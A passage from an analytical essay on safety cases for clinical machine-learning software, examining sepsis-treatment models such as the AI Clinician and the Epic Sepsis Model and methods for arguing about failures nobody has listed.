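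The 0.75 threshold also excludes some abrupt dose changes. The model's second-lowest vasopressor level has a typical dose of 0.04 and its highest has a typical dose of 0.786, so moving between them changes the dose by 0.746. That is almost as abrupt as a jump from zero to the highest level, but it is neither penalized in training nor counted in the test. Retraining could have replaced some large jumps with these slightly smaller ones. The results group all changes up to 0.75 together, so they cannot rule this out.

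### The safety case for the modified model

The top claim in the safety case is that the risk of delivering fluids and vasopressors in sepsis treatment is controlled. Jia and colleagues chose "controlled" because nobody can eliminate the risk in patients this ill. They split the claim into one about fluids and one about vasopressors. A diamond under the fluids claim marks its argument as undeveloped. They split the vasopressor claim by hazard. Only the sudden change hazard has an argument beneath it, and a second diamond marks the arguments for the other five as undeveloped.

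The claim about sudden changes depends on another, that the barriers against them are diverse and effective. Six claims support this:

| Barrier | Main evidence or control |
|---|---|
| Clinicians and training procedures | Nurses refer back to the doctor if they have a concern |
| Infusion pump | Alarm |
| Evaluation of the model | The counts of 60, 756 and 170 patients |
| Design of the model | The added information and the new penalty, with the other steps taken to meet R1 to R4 |
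| Selection of patient data | Recognised sepsis criteria and correction of extreme values |
| Interpretability | A ranking of the information that most influences the model |

The team also drew bow-tie diagrams, which put an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers in between. The event in one diagram is a sharp change in the model's recommendation, while the other shows a sharp change in the drug the patient receives, with the bad recommendation as one of several causes. Together, the diagrams show which barriers remain after the model gives a bad recommendation.

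Few safeguards act after the model recommends a jump in dose. Evaluation measures how often the model recommends a jump but does not stop one. Design and data selection act only before a recommendation appears. A pump alarm can detect a kinked line, but it has no basis for flagging a dose that a doctor has ordered. The safety of the 170 patients therefore depends on the doctor and the nurse, with any help interpretability gives them.

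The interpretability evidence offers little help with this hazard. Jia and colleagues trained a simpler model to imitate the policy and ranked the patient information that influenced it. The SOFA score ranked first for both the clinicians and the modified policy, which also gave weight to other sensible signs. This is reassuring about the model in general, but the simpler model only predicted whether a patient would get any vasopressor. The team deliberately discarded the size of the dose, so the analysis cannot distinguish a recommendation to start at the lowest level from one to start at the highest. A warning whenever the recommended dose differs sharply from the current one would help the doctor much more.

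### Four dangerous choices

The second analysis concerns the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning model from Imperial College London that also recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors. The University of York's project page, *Safety of the AI clinician*, describes a plan to review the regulations, define how such a system should behave, and test it in settings where no patient is at risk.

Good behaviour is hard to define when experts disagree about the right dose. Festor and colleagues therefore asked experts to identify clearly wrong choices, and arrived at four scenarios of under- or overdosing. They applied these scenarios to 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III, the public database of intensive-care records that Jia and colleagues had also used.

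| Scenario | Patient's condition | Dangerous choice | Decision points with this condition | Times clinicians made the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | Mean blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean blood pressure of 55 or less and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
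| D | Normal blood pressure, high pressure in the central veins and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The original AI Clinician learned from a reward for survival at 90 days. Festor and colleagues added a 30-point penalty for every choice that matched a scenario. They had found by trial and error that this was enough to change the policy. By their count, clinicians made a dangerous choice at 21,489 decision points, the original model at 20,079 and the modified model at 18,929. The modified model's total is 12% below the clinicians' and 6% below the original model's. The modified model recommends low doses of vasopressor more often, probably because the penalty discourages leaving low blood pressure untreated.

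The four rows for the clinicians add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the stated total. Festor and colleagues describe scenario C as a subset of A, so adding the rows counts some decisions twice, but that can explain at most 356 of the difference. Some decisions could also fall under both B and D, though a difference of exactly 1,000 looks more like an error in one digit. If 22,489 were correct, the modified model's improvement on the clinicians would be 16% instead of 12%. The conclusion would be much the same, but a reviewer should still ask for the correct number before accepting the safety case.

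The penalty was designed to remove dangerous recommendations, but 18,929 remained because the model still recommends a dangerous choice when it estimates that the later reward will outweigh the loss of 30 points. The penalty works like the large fixed weight in the antibiotic example, where enough small advantages could outweigh an allergy. A rule that blocked the four choices outright would work like the double minus and remove every dangerous recommendation, but it would also block those choices for the few patients who need them. Festor and colleagues mention that some patients with brain injuries have good reason for a high blood pressure target.

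Festor and colleagues also estimated each policy's overall performance in units of reward. The original model scored 99.5, the modified one 90 and the clinicians about 0. Festor and colleagues conclude that the model became safer without losing much performance. But these scores cannot be translated into lives saved. They were all calculated from records of patients whom doctors had treated, using the same kind of reward that the model had learned to maximise.

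The counts also come from the training data. AMLAS calls for verification on new cases, and a model may avoid dangerous choices less reliably for patients who were not in its training data. The 12% figure is therefore good evidence that the penalty changed the model's behaviour, but weaker evidence of how safe the model would be on a ward.

### The doctor as the last barrier

A dangerous recommendation harms a patient only if a doctor follows it. Festor's slides on this work leave the doctor's chance of catching the error as a question mark. The published counts allow the rest of the calculation. The four conditions in the table apply to about 16% of decision points (158,028 of 984,269, ignoring overlaps), and the modified model makes a dangerous choice at about 12% of those (18,929 of 158,028). If doctors catch a proportion k of these errors, the share that reaches patients is:

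0.16 × 0.12 × (1 − k)

| Errors that doctors catch | Dangerous choices that reach a patient | Share of all decision points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18,929 | 1.9% |
| 50% | 9,465 | 0.96% |
| 90% | 1,893 | 0.19% |

The doctors' catch rate, which is unknown, matters much more than the retraining, which removed 1,150 dangerous recommendations. Raising the catch rate from 50% to 56% would have about the same effect as the retraining, and raising it from 50% to 90% would have more than six times that effect.

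A catch rate of 90% is hard to believe for scenario A. Clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated at 54% of the decision points where it occurred, and a clinician who would have done nothing is unlikely to object when the model recommends doing nothing. If clinicians object only when they would have chosen differently, and the model's errors involve typical patients in this group, they would catch about 46% of the errors. They might catch fewer, because the model learned from clinicians' decisions and may make mistakes with the same patients.

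As in the retinal example, doctors can also do harm by overruling good advice, and the formula leaves this out. The modified model avoids the dangerous choice at about 139,000 of the 158,000 decision points. If doctors replaced its recommendation with a dangerous one at 1% of those 139,000 points, they would add about 1,390 dangerous choices. That is about three-quarters of the 1,893 they would miss if they caught 90% of the model's dangerous recommendations.

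If the safety case relies this heavily on the doctor, the doctor may also be blamed. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues argue in *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* that the usual arrangement risks reducing the clinician to a "sense check" on the software while leaving them legally responsible.

### Intensive-care doctors and unsafe advice

The Imperial group first tested whether advice changes doses at all. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 patient cases each on a computer. Each case came with no advice, what fellow doctors had prescribed, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a list of the patient information that had influenced it most. The AI recommendation moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an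 hour from the dose doctors chose without advice. With the explanation, the shift was 85 ml an hour, so the explanation made no real difference. The study did not compare safe with unsafe advice.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They used a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 doctors saw six patients. For each patient, the doctors chose doses, saw the AI's recommendation and chose again. They then said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation automatically. The researchers had invented all the recommendations and made them unsafe for two of each doctor's six patients. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply raise the vasopressor dose in a patient whose blood pressure was already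 high.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes cases where doctors asked for a senior colleague's opinion, assuming the colleague would have rejected the advice. Junior doctors asked for help more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), so a hospital relying on the 92% figure needs a senior doctor available at night.

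In one of the unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe advice to accepting it. Two switches are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but a study of doctors alone at a screen would miss this failure mode.

These results give a first value for Festor's question mark. At a catch rate of 83%, about 3,200 of the 18,929 dangerous recommendations would get through. The uncertainty range for the catch rate is 75% to 91%. At 75%, about 4,700 would get through, and at 91%, about 1,700.

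In practice, doctors would probably catch a smaller share of unsafe doses. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that they made the unsafe doses extreme, which may have made them easier to spot. The doctors had no time pressure and no other patients, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system in live use. Above all, a third of the advice in the study was unsafe, compared with about one in 52 recommendations from the modified AI Clinician, and people tend to miss rare problems more often than common ones.

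Doctors in the simulation also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If doctors on a real ward behaved the same way, and 1.9% of the advice was unsafe, they would stop about 159 unsafe recommendations and about 2,844 safe ones out of every 10,000. Only one objection in 19 would concern unsafe advice. Doctors who learn that their objections are usually unnecessary may stop objecting, even to unsafe advice.

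### Explanations and partial acceptance

Nineteen of the 38 doctors wore eye-tracking glasses that worked well enough to use. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) found that these doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) against 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the increase was on the recommendation itself. The doctors did not pay significantly more attention to the four kinds of explanation on the screen when the advice was unsafe, or go back to the chart or the monitor significantly more often.

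With so few doctors, the study could have missed a modest effect. But the interpretability barrier in Jia and colleagues' safety case requires doctors to use explanations to detect bad advice, and the study provides no evidence that they do. The doctors rated the explanations as useful, at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings of particular explanations did not correlate with how much they looked at them. A satisfaction survey is therefore very little evidence that this barrier works.

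A larger American experiment suggests that "catching" an error is too simple a description of what doctors do. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical-care physicians written cases chosen for their difficulty. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Always following the model's single recommendation would have led to a top-rated treatment in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose a top-rated treatment in 56.3%. All the physicians, whatever kind of advice they received, also decided one randomly selected case without advice, and they chose a top-rated treatment in 47.1% of those cases. The difference between 47.1% and 56.3% could be due to chance.

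The physicians often moved partway towards the advice, for example by accepting the fluid dose and changing the vasopressor. When the advice was poor, these neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be good than treatments further away. The physicians corrected some of the poor advice, but they also chose the exact treatment the model recommended more than three times as often as in the cases without advice, and this increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor.

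The format of the advice also affected doctors' choices. Those who saw a list of options to avoid chose a top-rated treatment in 42.9% of decisions, significantly less often than those who saw one recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues had expected less directive advice to protect doctors' own reasoning. A team that wants to turn the AI Clinician's four dangerous choices into on-screen warnings should therefore test the warnings on doctors first.

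### Hidden reasons and missing rules

The counts of dangerous choices include every clinician decision that matched one of the four scenarios, on the assumption that it was a mistake. The records contain the dose but usually not the reason for it. In scenario A, Festor and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were less ill by other measures, so some clinicians may have judged it tolerable. Some patients were near the end of life and on limited treatment, despite the team's efforts to exclude them. Doctors may also raise blood pressure on purpose after certain kinds of brain haemorrhage.

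The clinicians' total includes an unknown number of sound decisions, so part of the modified model's 12% improvement is on choices that didn't need improving. The 30-point penalty also applied to those sound decisions, which teaches the model to avoid a treatment that some patients need. According to Nagendran and colleagues, the data come from 2001 to 2012, so neither analysis covers changes in practice since then.

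Averages over past records can also conceal poor advice for the hardest cases. Sivaraman and colleagues used a standard method to estimate from the records of 6,928 patients how their own sepsis model would have performed. Overall, its estimated performance was better than the clinicians'. For patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, it was significantly worse than for other patients. It was also worse than the clinicians' for this group, but the estimate was too uncertain to confirm that difference. Doctors would most want advice for these patients. The AI Clinician is a different model, but its overall score of 90 could hide the same pattern.

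Another objection is that the experts' choice of hazards decided the result. Festor and colleagues accept that their four scenarios may look arbitrary, and they list further dangers that a finished system would have to address, such as giving rapid fluids to a patient with heart failure. Comparing the two analyses strengthens the objection. Jia and Habli worked on both analyses, which studied the same two treatments using the same database. Yet Festor and colleagues' scenarios omit sudden changes of dose, which affected 35% of patients under the other analysis's model, because each scenario covers a single dose. Neither paper reports whether its correction made the other's hazard better or worse.

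The selection also determines which recommendations can count as unsafe. The four conditions cover about 16% of decision points, so no recommendation at the other 84% can count as unsafe, whatever the dose. For example, if a model recommended a harmful amount of fluid for a patient with normal blood pressure and only 5 litres of accumulated fluid, the recommendation would not be recorded as unsafe.

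The rules exclude a few of the 25 combinations, and the learned model chooses among those that remain. Experts can agree that maximum vasopressor is wrong for most patients with high blood pressure without agreeing on the right dose. If experts could write enough rules to fully define safe treatment, a program could apply them directly, as OaSiS did with chemotherapy protocols, and nobody would need a learned model.

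That answer justifies using both, but it gives no safety argument for the model's choices among the permitted doses. Jia and colleagues suggest running the model in "silent mode" before any clinical trial, so that it makes recommendations for real patients but nobody acts on them. Specialists could then review a random sample of the recommendations that broke no rule, to find dangerous advice that the experts never thought to prohibit. They still could not observe what the recommended dose would have done, because the patient would have received the doctor's dose instead.

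## Arguing about failures that nobody has listed

More than half of US hospitals use record software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis by scoring every hospital patient several times an hour and shows an alert when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by the time researchers at the University of Michigan published a large independent test in 2021.

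The test covered nearly 40,000 hospital stays. It mainly measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it. Guessing would give 50%. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and the researchers found 63%. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, adds that it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study. The most damaging figure is probably from Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 (7%) whom clinicians had not treated promptly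 with antibiotics.

### What Epic's evidence had left out

Epic had plenty of data, from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, but its definition of sepsis was a problem. It counted the patients whom hospitals had billed for sepsis, and it timed the onset by the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by flagging patients whom clinicians were already treating. A patient whose sepsis everyone missed might never count as an error. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. Epic's evidence supported a claim under that definition, but hospitals needed evidence that the model would alert clinicians to sepsis they did not already suspect.

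A second University of Michigan study, described in the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), tested that claim on 77,000 patients. The AUC was 87% when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they used only scores from before a clinician ordered a blood culture.

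The pandemic exposed another weakness. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. Alerts rose by 43% although the number of patients fell by 35%. Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The study did not check whether the extra alerts were wrong, and the remaining patients were sicker, but even correct alerts burden a short-staffed ward.

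The first version of the model was a logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum of the patient's data, so none of this happened because the model was too complicated to understand.

ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* covers a study in which patients got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital when their physicians received the model's alerts. A poor AUC therefore does not prove that an alert does harm.

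Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a newer consensus definition of sepsis, called Sepsis-3, which Epic says did not exist when it built the first model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, and it beat the first version at all of them. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint, tested it at three Boston-area hospitals and found that the result depends heavily on how one counts:

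| Version | Evaluation | Scores counted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic | Sepsis as billed, timed by clinicians' actions | 76–83% |
| 1 | Michigan, 2021 | Before clinicians intervened | 63% |
| 1 | Michigan, 2024 | Whole stay | 87% |
| 1 | Michigan, 2024 | Before a blood culture order | 53% |
| 2 | Wong and colleagues | One result per visit | 82–92% |
| 2 | Tuttle and colleagues | One result per stay | 86% |
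| 2 | Tuttle and colleagues | Every score, checked against the next eight hours | 62% |

The four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients and the Boston hospitals had not, which may explain part of the difference between the last two evaluations. Both evaluations still count a patient as having sepsis only if somebody ordered cultures and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody treated are missing from the new evidence too, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge.

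### The missing claim

Even if a team has controlled every hazard on its list, the total risk has two parts:

total risk = risk from listed failures + risk from unlisted failures

The evidence about controls covers only the risk from listed failure modes. To conclude that the system is acceptably safe, the team also has to claim that the risk from unlisted ones is small. This is slightly weaker than the claim in the penicillin example that the team has identified every credible failure mode, because a missing failure mode adds little risk if it is rare and mild.

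As evidence, teams usually describe their search for failures, including who took part, which guide words they used and how long they spent. This shows effort, but we could judge the remaining risk from it only if we knew what share of failures such searches usually find, which the small avionics trial could not establish.

The sepsis model shows that a safety case can fail because nobody listed a reason to distrust its evidence, even if the hazard itself is in the log. A SHARD session would very likely have produced the failure "alert arrives after clinicians have already acted", because "late" is one of the guide words. The team would then have looked at the test results, which timed sepsis by the clinicians' actions, and might well have concluded that the hazard was under control.

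### Looking for reasons the argument is wrong

One response is to make doubt the starting point. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, propose that confidence in a claim should depend on how many reasons for doubting it the team has eliminated. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt". An eliminative argument sets out the doubts about each claim and each item of evidence, and then shows why particular doubts no longer apply. The literature distinguishes defeaters by what they attack:

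| Defeater | What it attacks | Example for the first sepsis model |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Most alerts come after clinicians already suspect sepsis |
| Undermining | The evidence | Billing codes do not reliably identify patients who had sepsis |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Good results at three health systems may not carry over to a hospital with many cancer patients |

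The Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have built a fuller method around the same idea. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), asks for steps that are deductive wherever possible, meaning that the upper claim must be true if the lower ones are. This exposes missing claims. "We have controlled these 20 hazards" does not entail "the system is safe", so the team has to add "no other hazard matters" and find evidence for it. The team then writes counterclaims and countercases, which argue that the system is unsafe, partly to offset the confirmation bias that critics say safety cases encourage. The finished document records these challenges and the answers to them.

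Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call the goal "indefeasible confidence", which roughly means that the team has considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change its conclusion.

This goal has the same problem as the hazard list, because "we have overlooked no important doubt" is a claim about a search, just like "we have overlooked no important hazard". If a team has written down ten doubts and eliminated nine, the score of nine out of ten is no evidence about whether they missed an eleventh. Bloomfield and Rushby include residual risk among the things to assess, along with the logic, the probabilities and the challenges. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which tried the method on a safety case for advanced AI, notes their warning that the absolute probabilities for high-level claims have little significance and are useful only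 for comparison. A hospital therefore can't treat a figure of 95% for the top-level claim as the chance that the software is safe.

I still think this proposal needs the fewest resources of the five in this section, and I would start with it. Singh described billing codes as well recognised to be unreliable, so a reviewer who knew how hospitals bill and was assigned to attack Epic's evidence would probably have found its main flaw. The same reviewer in 2018 would not have predicted COVID-19. They might have written "a new illness could change who is in the hospital", but no evidence available at the time could have eliminated that doubt.

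### Counting harm whatever its cause

A statistical test doesn't need a list of failures, because it counts harm from every cause, whether or not anyone had thought of it beforehand. If the software causes harm in a proportion p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n, the rough rule used in earlier sections.

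To show that harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, a team needs about 30,000 cases without any harm. If one harm occurs in n cases, the upper limit on the harm rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the team needs about 47,000 cases. A hospital with 200 dangerous penicillin orders a year would need 150 years to collect 30,000 of them, and ten such hospitals together would need 15 years.

This argument also depends on reviewers noticing the harm. If they detect only half of the cases in which the software hurt a patient, a record of n cases with no detected harm supports a limit of 6/n instead of 3/n. This is a serious problem for sepsis, because a missed case looks like an ordinary death from infection.

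Conservative Bayesian inference can reduce the number of cases by giving credit for what the team already knows. The team states one belief about the failure rate, such as "we are 90% sure that it is no more than 1 in 100,000". The method then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement. Here, that means a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is just above the 1 in 10,000 the team wants to rule out. Writing θ for the initial confidence, the number of harm-free cases that will make the team 95% sure the rate is no more than 1 in 10,000 is:

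n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (1/10,000 − 1/100,000)

| Initial confidence (θ) | Harm-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 75% | 20,500 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | None |

The reduction in required cases comes entirely from the team's initial confidence. A team that starts out 95% sure needs no cases, and one that is only 50% sure needs slightly more than under the simple rule. If the 90% rests on the hazard analysis and the design reviews, the original problem remains, now expressed as a number. But the team must at least state that number, so a reviewer can ask what justifies it.

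Both calculations assume that future patients will resemble past ones. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains that this is hard to defend because a measured failure rate depends on how often the inputs that trigger failures occur, and in a complex setting nobody can fully describe that distribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model harms 1 in 100 patients on a certain drug and nobody else. If 1% of patients take the drug, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. If a new guideline raises the share to 10%, the rate rises to 1 in 1,000, even though the software is the same and few of 30,000 earlier cases involved harm.

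Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, deal with part of this by stating the distribution explicitly in the argument as an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input will occur in use. They combine the profile with tests of how the model responds to small changes in its inputs, and estimate the probability that the model will misclassify a random input. In a clinical version, a hospital could substitute its own mix of patients before buying the software. That would help with a known difference, such as a large cancer ward, but it would not have helped in March 2020, when no profile included COVID-19.

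### Estimating the failures still unseen

The Good-Turing method estimates how likely the next case is to show a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it during wartime codebreaking, ecologists have used related methods to estimate how many species they have missed, and software testers have borrowed it to decide when to stop testing. The estimate is simple:

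chance of a new type in the next case ≈ types seen exactly once / cases reviewed

To see why it works, suppose all the reviewed cases are shuffled. The last case shows a type not found in any of the others only if that type occurred exactly once. So the proportion of cases that would have shown a new type, had they come last, is the number of types seen once divided by the number of cases.

Suppose that a hospital runs the learned penicillin alert silently on 5,000 orders, and pharmacists review every one. They find 60 failures, with at most one in each order:

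| Failure type | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Missed an allergy in a scanned letter | 24 |
| Needless warning because of a childhood rash | 17 |
| Missed an allergy recorded under a brand name | 9 |
| Needless warning because of a relative's allergy | 4 |
| Six other types | Once each |

The estimate is 6/5,000, or 0.12%. If the hospital handles 50,000 orders a year, it would at first see about 60 failures a year of a type not seen before, and fewer as reviewers discover the new types. Because only six types were seen once, the true figure could easily be half or double the estimate. The estimate is still more informative than a statement that experts searched carefully, because it is based on what the software did rather than on what people imagined it might do.

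However, the estimate does not account for severity. It is 0.12% whether all six rare types are needless warnings or one is a missed anaphylaxis, and the unseen types could be more or less severe than the seen ones. Expected harm is the sum of each type's probability multiplied by its severity, but the method estimates only the total of the probabilities. A team could apply it to severe failures alone, but if the review found none, the estimate would be zero. The team would then have to use the earlier limit of 3/5,000, or 0.06%, for all severe failures combined.

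The result also depends on how the reviewers sort failures into types. If they put all six rare types under "unusual record", no type occurs exactly once and the estimate falls to zero without any change in the software. A team using the method should define its categories before it counts, and have somebody else do the sorting. It must still assume that next year's orders will resemble the 5,000.

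No published clinical safety case appears to use Good-Turing estimation. That is a pity, since hospitals that run software silently before launch already review the patient cases and would need only to sort the failures by type and count each type. I would treat the estimate as a guide to whether the review has gone on long enough, not as a measure of risk.

### Limiting what the system can do

Developers may be able to limit the effects of failures that nobody can list. They can write what Burton calls a safety contract, which requires the output to meet stated guarantees for every input that meets stated assumptions. The guarantees can be much simpler than a full specification of the right answer. For example, a program can easily check that a recommended vasopressor dose is no more than 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute above the current one. The check works whatever went wrong inside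 the model. Burton expects that for many applications, developers won't be able to make a convincing argument unless they also restrict the situations in which they use the system, or accept that it will sometimes give no answer.

Such a limit covers only some errors. Four wrong steps of 0.25 in a row still add up to 1.0, a dose that doctors rarely exceed. A ceiling also doesn't help a patient who is getting too little. In many industries, engineers can fall back on a safe state, such as stopping a train when the signalling fails. A patient with septic shock has no such state, because withholding treatment is also dangerous.

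Even software that only raises alerts can make care less safe, because clinicians may not carry on as before if it fails. Suppose clinicians recognise 80% of sepsis cases in time on their own, and an alert catches half of the rest, for a total of 90%. If they come to rely on the alert and their own share drops to 60%, the total falls back to 80% (60% + half of 40%). Any further drop leaves patients worse off than without the software.

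The less an alert adds, the less clinicians have to rely on it before it does harm. If it mostly repeats what they already suspect, as the first Epic model seems to have done, it might catch only a tenth of the cases they miss. The total caught then starts at 82%, and the benefit is lost if clinicians become less vigilant and their own share drops from 80% to below 78%, which can happen without anyone noticing.

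Limits can introduce failures of their own. Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals silence repeated sepsis alerts, because at one setting staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case within the next 12 hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC in their score-by-score analysis fell from 62% to 53%. They think early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, silenced later alerts that would have come at the right time. The practical effect may be smaller, since a nurse who has seen the first alert may keep an eye on the patient. But if the nurse dismissed it as false, muting removes the reminder when it would be correct. A hospital that listed muting in its hazard log as a control for alert fatigue would need to add this hazard too.

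### Keeping the case open after release

In a dynamic safety case, the developers connect claims to measurements that continue during use. The claim "staff can cope with the number of alerts", for example, might be connected to a weekly count. If the count passes a threshold, the claim no longer has support, and a named person must investigate, restrict the system or switch it off. Dong and colleagues suggest monitoring the main quantities in their reliability estimate in the same way, so that the argument changes when the operational profile does. Fox and Thomson's guardian functions, mentioned earlier, were an early version of this idea, built into the software.

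The pandemic figures allow a rough test of such a rule. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 cases, the 24 hospitals together had between 863 and 983 sepsis alerts a day. A rule to investigate if the weekly average exceeded 1,000 a day would have triggered about three weeks after the first case. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, so the nurses were nearly as fast as the rule would have been. A rule based on the share of patients with an alert, set at 10%, would have triggered a week sooner, because the number of patients was falling. Good thresholds are easy to choose in hindsight, and counts at a single hospital would vary more. Still, the comparison suggests that the monitoring plan should include a telephone number for worried nurses to call.

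Monitoring can catch causes of failure that nobody would have listed. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes a system that looks for changes in hospital data over a rolling 14-day window. The system detected no shift after an upgrade to a more sensitive version of a heart test, which any team might have listed as a danger, but it did detect a shift after changes in how often one hospital used two other blood tests.

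The choice of measurement matters, though. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models that predict kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two hospitals. At one of them, false alarms from all three models increased over the years, probably because staff were recording more observations for each patient. The AUC and the share of patients who developed these conditions stayed about the same, so a team that monitored only the AUC would have missed the increase in false alarms.

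Two objections to dynamic safety cases are harder to answer with better measurements. First, patients are exposed to a failure before anyone can detect it, so monitoring limits the number of people harmed but does not justify the first use. Second, evidence that a model performs poorly does not by itself lead hospitals to stop using it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan test, more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version of the Epic model, according to Epic's figures in Wong and colleagues. Some may have had local evidence that it worked, and the first version did better at some of the four health systems in the 2026 study than it had at Michigan in 2021. But many hospitals had probably not agreed on what result would make them act.

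Stopping the software also gets harder once staff depend on it. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently side by side, but could not because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. A stopping rule therefore needs a fallback that staff have practised, such as regular sepsis checks by nurses. Without one, the people in charge may reasonably decide that switching off a bad alert is more dangerous than keeping it.

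### Is a fallible claim enough?

None of these proposals proves that the risk from unlisted failures is small. Some philosophers and engineers think proof is the wrong thing to ask for. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, argue that "this system is acceptably safe" is a claim to fallible knowledge, meaning it can be well justified and still turn out to be false. They think infallible knowledge of an AI system's safety is out of reach because there is a gap between what developers intend and what the system does, its inner workings are hard to interpret, and the same model may be used in many settings and for very large numbers of people. Their example is software that predicts when a patient is ready to come off a ventilator. The claim that it is safe may hold at one hospital with trained staff and fail at another, so people must remain free to challenge it.

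They also distinguish the factual question of whether the system meets the agreed safety threshold from the value judgements of whether that threshold is right and whether the hospital ought to deploy the system. Hospital boards tend to merge these questions. On this view, a board can accept every claim in the safety case and still decide against the software.

The stricter view is that a system should not be used at all if its safety argument lacks a closed list of hazards, because patients did not agree to help find the missing ones and the developer, who profits from the sale, should carry the burden of proof. Bloomfield and Rushby's standard of indefeasible confidence is similar, though they allow for residual risk.

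The strict view rules out too much if applied consistently. Even the original penicillin rule never had a complete list of possible failures. Regulators license new drugs without knowing all the side effects. They rely on trials, restrictions on who may take the drug, and reporting after approval. Refusing a useful sepsis alert also harms the patients whose sepsis it would have caught.

But the appeal to fallible knowledge has two weaknesses. First, Kaas and Habli say that a justified belief counts as knowledge only if a reliable process produced it. Nobody has shown that writing safety cases for learned software reliably leads to true beliefs about its safety, and the evidence from older industries is thin. Second, good and bad safety cases are both fallible. Epic could have described its 2018 claims as fallible knowledge, but that description would not have led a hospital to check how Epic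 had defined sepsis. The comparison with drugs also favours the strict side in one respect, because drug trials measure harm to patients, whereas most of the evidence about the Epic model measures how well it sorts them by risk.

In practice, the two sides differ over how bad an unlisted failure could be and how soon someone would notice it. If a pharmacist checks every order, an unlisted failure in the penicillin alert usually leads to a telephone call, but one in software that changes drug doses by itself at night may kill a patient. For software of that kind, I think the strict view is right until there is good evidence that the limits on the software will hold.

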